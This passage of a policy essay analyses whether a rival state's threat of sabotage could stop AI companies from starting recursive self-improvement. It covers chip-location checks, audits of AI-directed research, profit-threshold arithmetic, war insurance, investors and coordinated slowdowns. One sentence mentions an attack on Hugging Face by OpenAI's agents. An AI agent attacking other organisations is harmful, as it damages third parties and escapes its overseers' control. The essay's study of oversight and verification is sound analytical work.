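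Secrecy also distorts a rival's choice of targets. Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish its main conclusions, so more public evidence now points to Anthropic than to competitors that may be equally far along. A rival that relied on this evidence would be most likely to attack the company that had been most open. After seeing that, other companies would probably be less willing to give METR access.

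### What verification could add, and who would have to agree

Verification would let an innocent company prove its innocence. One method is to check where chips are. A chip sends a signed reply to a message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia has developed optional software that could help with such checks, though its main purpose is to let data centre customers monitor the performance and health of their chips.

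Location checks could help uncover a hidden data centre or a missing shipment of chips. They are less useful against a frontier company, whose largest sites are already well known. A rival would need to know what the chips at those sites are doing, which requires somebody to look inside.

Inspectors could compare the number of chips at a site with the company's records of research and customer use. If a company has a million chips and its records account for 900,000, the inspectors should ask about the other 100,000. They would also need to know how much of the recorded research was directed by AI. Zinner describes a plan in Anthropic's safety policy to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. An auditor with access to such records could check whether people were still making the important decisions.

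In late 2026 almost nothing like this exists. The nearest thing to an audit for recursion is METR's study of Anthropic, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems. The study also took 11 weeks of work, which would be too slow if a recursion took three. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Six American companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December under their accord with the White House.

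Government testing mostly concerns models that are nearly ready for release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before deployment and plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to the government's answer in UK Parliament's records. But the testing depends on companies' cooperation, and in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

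When the site is private, several parties can refuse:

| Check | What it could reveal | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Hidden or diverted computing power | The chipmaker and the chips' owner |
| Inspection of a rented data centre | How many chips each customer uses | The cloud company, the developer and perhaps other customers |
| Audit of research records | How much people still direct the research | The developer |
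| Testing before release | What a finished model can do | The developer |

If the inspectors worked for a foreign government, or reported to one, the company's home government would have to agree too. The U.S. government, for example, might object that the inspectors would learn things its export controls are meant to protect.

Governments have solved part of this problem before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, including American ones. If an owner refuses, a 1998 law lets the US government seek a search warrant, although the president can turn down an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty also lets companies shield trade secrets that inspectors don't need to see.

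An AI treaty could copy the warrants, but copying the protection of secrets would be harder. Inspectors can test a plant for a banned chemical without learning how the company makes its legal products more cheaply than its competitors. To tell whether an AI company has begun a recursion, they would have to study how it does its research, the secret it most wants to keep. To protect that secret, inspectors could report only a verdict, much as METR did. China would then have to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see, so it would probably insist on helping to choose them.

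## How commercial incentives respond to a threat of sabotage

Good inspections would help a rival aim its threats at the right company, but that company would stop only if its executives expected to do better by stopping. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the AI race as a game between two countries, each of which can proceed normally or speed up by neglecting safety. They show how both countries can choose to speed up even though both would gain by slowing down together. But they assume that countries guide their firms' choices. If companies choose for themselves, a threat has to affect a company's own profits and losses, which can differ greatly from what its country gains or loses.

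### The chance of sabotage that would stop a company

Suppose a company is deciding whether to begin an intelligence recursion. It would spend C on the project and earn B if the project succeeded. With probability s, a rival state sabotages the project. The company then earns nothing from it and loses a further L in wrecked equipment and departing customers. Its expected profit is:

(1 − s)B − sL − C

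A company that cares only about expected profit continues while this is above zero. It stops only when:

s > (B − C) / (B + L)

If, purely for illustration, B = 40, C = 5 and L = 10 in billions of dollars, the company stops when the chance of sabotage is above 35/50, or 70%. At 60% it still expects to make $5 billion, so even a rival that is more likely than not to attack could fail to deter it.

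The country as a whole may want the company to stop at a much lower risk of sabotage. If sabotage would also cost other people $100 billion, for example because banks and hospitals lost their computer services, the country would want the company to stop when the chance of sabotage was above 35/150, or about 23%. Between 23% and 70%, the company goes ahead even though the country would rather it stopped. At 50%, the company expects a profit of $10 billion and everyone else expects a loss of $50 billion.

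The company's threshold also depends on its circumstances:

| Circumstances | The company stops above |
|---|---|
| The basic case | 70% |
| It has already spent the $5 billion, or owes it anyway | 80% |
| The state or an insurer covers the $10 billion loss | 88% |
| Stopping would lose it $20 billion of business to a competitor | 110% |
| It would have to pay for the $100 billion of damage to others | 23% |

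The 88% figure also applies if sabotage ruins only the project, because L is then zero. The figure quantifies Rehman and colleagues' objection that being sabotaged is little worse than stopping.

A threshold of 110% means that no threat of sabotage would stop the company, since no probability exceeds 100%. Even certain sabotage would cost it only $15 billion, less than the $20 billion it would lose by stopping. An order that bound every competitor would remove the $20 billion loss and bring the threshold back to 70%. The company would also have to consider the penalties for disobeying.

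### How far to trust the numbers

The 110% figure assumes that a company keeps the $20 billion of business even if a rival wrecks its project, an assumption that favours defiance. If the competitor would take that business anyway, the threshold falls to 55/70, or about 79%. Sabotage could then deter the company, but only if it was very likely.

The expected payoff matters even more. A company that expected to earn $400 billion instead of $40 billion would stop only if the chance of sabotage were above 96%. The executives who believe most strongly in recursive self-improvement are therefore the hardest to deter, and they may also be the most likely to attempt it.

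Nobody can measure the chance of sabotage to within a few percentage points. Executives might dismiss a danger that no American AI company has yet experienced, or overreact to it after the first attack. The model also treats sabotage as a single event that ends the project. If an attack only caused a delay, the company would keep part of B and be harder to stop.

Executives may care about more than profit. A director who feared losing control of the system might vote to stop well below the 70% threshold, or even with no foreign threat. The country's 23% threshold is also uncertain because it leaves out any benefit to other people. If a successful project would bring them $50 billion, the country's threshold would rise to 42.5%.

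The percentages help identify what would make a company easier or harder to deter, and some of those factors leave evidence. They are still not useful as forecasts.

### Who pays after an attack

Companies cannot easily insure against a state's attack. After Iran struck Amazon's Gulf data centres, the company gave customers credits that reportedly cost it about $150 million. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* adds that insurance did not cover the damage. Policies typically exclude war, according to a specialist at the broker Gallagher.

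A company can buy separate war cover, but the price depends on recent events. According to an executive at Aon, another large broker, $100 million of cover in the Middle East cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by April (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). Before the war, a data centre developer could buy at most $3 billion of cover for one property. If insurers still offered that much, the premium at these rates would have risen from $7.5 million to $150 million a year.

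Even $3 billion is small compared with the cost of the largest sites. Construction at a single location can cost $20 billion before the owner installs the computers, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). Wilde, a lawyer who represents policyholders, expects that some projects may eventually have $30 billion of insurable value (*Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty*, 2026). The owner of such a site would bear most of the loss from a missile strike, which should make it take the threat seriously.

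It is less clear whether insurance covers damage from covert cyberattacks, which MAIM mainly relies on. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. Insurers have adopted exclusions written for cyberattacks, often based on model language that the Lloyd's Market Association introduced in 2021. Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained* notes that insurers have rarely invoked them. Some may now try to refuse claims for attacks by state-sponsored groups, according to McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*.

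If a saboteur stays anonymous, the insurer may have to pay, and the company's threshold moves towards 88%. If the saboteur claims responsibility, the insurer has better grounds for refusing to pay, so the attack hurts the company more, but the home government then knows whom to retaliate against.

Insurance sold at a fair price doesn't weaken a threat. If the premium equaled the chance of sabotage multiplied by the loss, the company would pay in advance what it otherwise expected to lose, and its threshold would stay at 70%. The threshold reaches 88% only when someone else covers the loss at no charge to the company. Executives who had ignored a diplomat's warning might even respond to a rising premium.

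Governments are more likely than insurers to cover losses from sabotage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and builders without that cover struggled to get loans. In 2002 Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks without charging them a premium in advance. Lenders would welcome a similar programme for data centres, and it would make foreign threats less effective.

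Aviation shows that insurers may also stay in a dangerous market without such help. When the Middle East conflict escalated in 2026, they mostly negotiated higher premiums instead of issuing formal notices to exclude the region, according to *How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact* (Rosanes, 2026). Lessons from Russia's war in Ukraine had made them willing to try this. Insurers of data centres may be less patient, because a data centre can't be moved out of a war zone as an aircraft can.

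### What investors have accepted so far

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale covered risks to the business. The company warned that its technology might threaten humanity's existence, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the risks that stood out. Investors still made the share sale a record the following month, despite these warnings.

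Investors learn to discount the dangers listed in a prospectus, because the company lists them partly to protect itself from lawsuits and doesn't say how likely they are. Investors might still respond to a threat of sabotage, since a specific warning from Beijing or a first successful attack would give them much more information.

The filing gives better evidence of what slowing down would cost Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the company's computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could also default on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to computers. In the model, money that a company owes anyway raises its threshold from 70% to 80%, so a threat would work better before the company signed its contracts than afterwards. But a company that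 gave up a recursion could still use the computers to serve customers.

But Anthropic may not keep those customers. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If its executives believe this, Anthropic resembles the company with the 110% threshold, or at least the one with the 79% threshold. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. It could have covered the model's $10 billion loss with less than a tenth of that.

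Share prices show little sign that investors punish companies for being targets. Amazon's shares rose by about 3% despite the Gulf strikes, according to a news summary from AllMind. This is weak evidence, since many other things move Amazon's shares and $150 million in credits is less than a thousandth of what the company has committed to infrastructure in 2026. Its cloud chief stayed optimistic about the region, according to the title of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*. Slow growth seems to worry investors more. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when it reported that revenue had grown by 45% in three months, because people had hoped for better.

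Unhappy shareholders would also struggle to make Anthropic stop. They can sell their shares, but they can't outvote its seven founders on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Lenders are probably easier to deter than AI developers, because they don't share in the developer's profits. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion for a data centre, expects $0.8 billion in interest, and would recover nothing if an attack destroyed the building. The bank expects to lose money if the chance of destruction is above 0.8/10.8, or about 7%. A threat far too weak to stop a developer could therefore stop a bank from financing the developer's next data centre. This works only if the rival threatens the building, since the bank has no reason to care about a spoiled training run as long as the loan is repaid on time.

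News of an attack may reach lenders and investors quickly. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. The attorney general can delay disclosure if it would endanger national security. Disclosure would help a rival state spread its warning to the rest of the industry, if the company recognised the damage as sabotage.

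### Slow down, harden, disperse or hide

Besides continuing or stopping, a threatened company could slow down by keeping people in charge of the research, which is the response that MAIM's proponents want. Suppose this slower project also costs $5 billion, would earn $25 billion, and carries only a 10% chance of sabotage. The company expects to make $16.5 billion from it. In the basic case, the slower project becomes more attractive than a full recursion once the recursion's chance of sabotage passes 37%, well below the 70% needed to make the company give up altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats can steer development towards safer methods, and this would take a much lower chance of sabotage than an outright ban would.

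The calculation depends on the rival leaving the slower project alone. If the rival were equally likely to attack either project, the company would always choose the recursion, because it would earn more at no greater risk. A competitor that raced ahead could also take some of the slower project's earnings.

A company could instead improve its project's digital security or protect its buildings. Suppose it faces a 75% chance of sabotage, which is enough to make it stop in the basic case. If better security would cut the chance to 50%, the project would again be worth $10 billion, so the company would pay up to that amount for the security before it considered stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja count such spending as a benefit of the threat because it takes money away from research, but better security also makes the next threat less believable.

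There is little public evidence about how much AI companies spend on security. When Anthropic strengthened its protection against model theft in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That decision matches the proponents' prediction that companies will stay exposed. But Anthropic made it before the Gulf strikes and before models became as valuable as they are now.

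Iran's recent strikes have led the United Arab Emirates to consider dispersed sites, underground construction and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project, according to *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored* (Dalatey, 2026). The government making that decision has seen its country bombed. A private company building in Texas has much less reason to pay for such protection.

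Dispersal has to cover a wide area to work. Amazon groups its data centres into zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), the Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon later said that the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what its services there were designed to withstand. It advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did. According to AllMind's summary, some laws require companies to keep data inside a country, which can make such a move illegal.

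In the model, spreading the work over several sites might halve the further loss to $5 billion, which would raise the threshold from 70% to 78%. If it also added $3 billion to the cost, the threshold would be only 71%. Dispersal therefore helps mainly by making it less likely that one attack ends the project. Apart from sabotage, companies also have reason to disperse because no single place can easily supply enough electricity. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and in 2025 Microsoft connected large AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. Threats to a single building may therefore lose force over the next few years even if companies ignore them.

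Of the four responses, hiding costs a company the least. The company could rent computers through intermediaries, stop publishing its research, or keep its best model for internal use, and it can defend all of these as protecting trade secrets. Any of them might lower the chance that a rival state finds the project, but they also make a nervous rival more likely to attack innocent companies, which makes deterrence worse for the company's competitors too. Only slowing down gives the rival what it wanted, because hardening, dispersing and hiding all let the company continue.

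### What companies might ask of their government

A threatened company would probably also turn to the US government. It might ask for help with security, a promise to retaliate, or public money if an attack succeeded. The first two would make sabotage less likely and the last would reduce the damage to the company, so each would weaken the threat. Such protection might still be worth having, and a government that wanted companies to hold back could offer it only to those that kept people in charge of their research.

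Companies can lobby quickly when a government restricts them. Within days of the June order on its models, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it (Fortune, 2026). A company would presumably fight an order to stop a recursion just as hard, especially if officials seemed to be passing on a Chinese demand. But a company can't be sure that officials will listen. The same week, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, which gave it less reason to defend Anthropic.

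The market might instead push companies towards caution. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four ways AI companies can earn money: selling to businesses, consumers and governments, and using their own models. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so they demand safer products. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm falls on other people.

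A recursion takes place in the last of these markets, where a company uses its own models and there is no customer to demand anything. CNAS warns that internal use can hide risks that governments find difficult to manage. A bank that buys Claude might insist that the service it uses be protected against foreign attack, but it has little reason to ask how Anthropic designs the next model, and Anthropic would not tell it.

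CNAS wants companies to bear more of the costs they impose on others. It recommends laws that settle in advance who is liable when someone misuses an AI system or the system misbehaves, support for AI insurance, and mandatory reports to the government on the most serious risks from companies' internal use of AI. It would also require new AI infrastructure to meet basic safety and security conditions to be approved.

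CNAS did not design these measures for sabotage deterrence, but liability could close the gap between the company's 70% threshold and the country's 23%. If the company had to pay for all $100 billion of damage to others, it would want to stop at the same threshold as the country. Few companies could pay that much. If this one could lose only $30 billion before going bankrupt, its threshold would be 50%. Courts might also refuse to hold a company liable for the results of a foreign state's sabotage, so Congress would have to make that liability explicit in law.

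Threats of sabotage might not restrain an AI company that had become too big to fail. CNAS points out that the government would have less power to protect national security if one provider reached that size. The company could expect a rescue after an attack, so it would behave as though it had free insurance. CNAS adds that developers find it harder to agree on safety practices when there are many of them.

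### Companies that want to slow down together

If competition keeps a company from stopping, the company should welcome a limit that also binds its competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic founder, Jared Kaplan.

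Anthropic's chief executive made a similar request in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he did not want them to halt training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. This is the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they advance AI. The third is an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments.

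*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours with a call to slow frontier AI development. Policymakers' reactions were more mixed, according to the journalist Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the AI leaders' response as a rare moment of agreement but notes that other forces were still pushing for speed.

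Trent thinks that warnings about human extinction serve Anthropic as marketing, and that slowing frontier AI development would protect the companies that already lead. He has a point, since slowing everyone equally would tend to preserve their lead. But Musk also agreed, even though his company had the least computing power of the five leading American developers that Epoch AI compared. The rules that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would also exempt small newcomers, because they would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

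Anthropic's conduct fits the model better than it fits pure marketing or pure conscience. It accepted the measure that puts it at little disadvantage to its competitors, and agreed to the part that would set it back more only if they did the same. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from its share prospectus, where he found no promise to slow down alone. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and his speed limit on self-improving AI.

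Executives risk very little by endorsing a common limit before one exists, and none of these leaders has had to obey a limit that hurt his own company and helped another. Their statements are still evidence that a government could restrain the industry with less resistance than the June dispute suggests. But the leaders were responding to AI's faster progress and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so their statements don't show that a foreign threat would produce the same agreement. Some executives might reject a limit they had supported if it looked like surrender to China.

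Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A promise by five developers to release better products more slowly might break that law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. CNAS wants officials to explain when AI companies may work together on safety. The Defense Production Act is one possible route, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

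An American agreement would still leave Chinese competitors free to continue. Suppose all five American developers stopped, and each lost $5 billion of business to Chinese companies instead of $20 billion to one another. Each would then prefer to continue, and have a reason to lobby for an exemption, unless the chance of sabotage was above 80%. Beijing could remove this loss by holding back its own companies while it threatened American ones.
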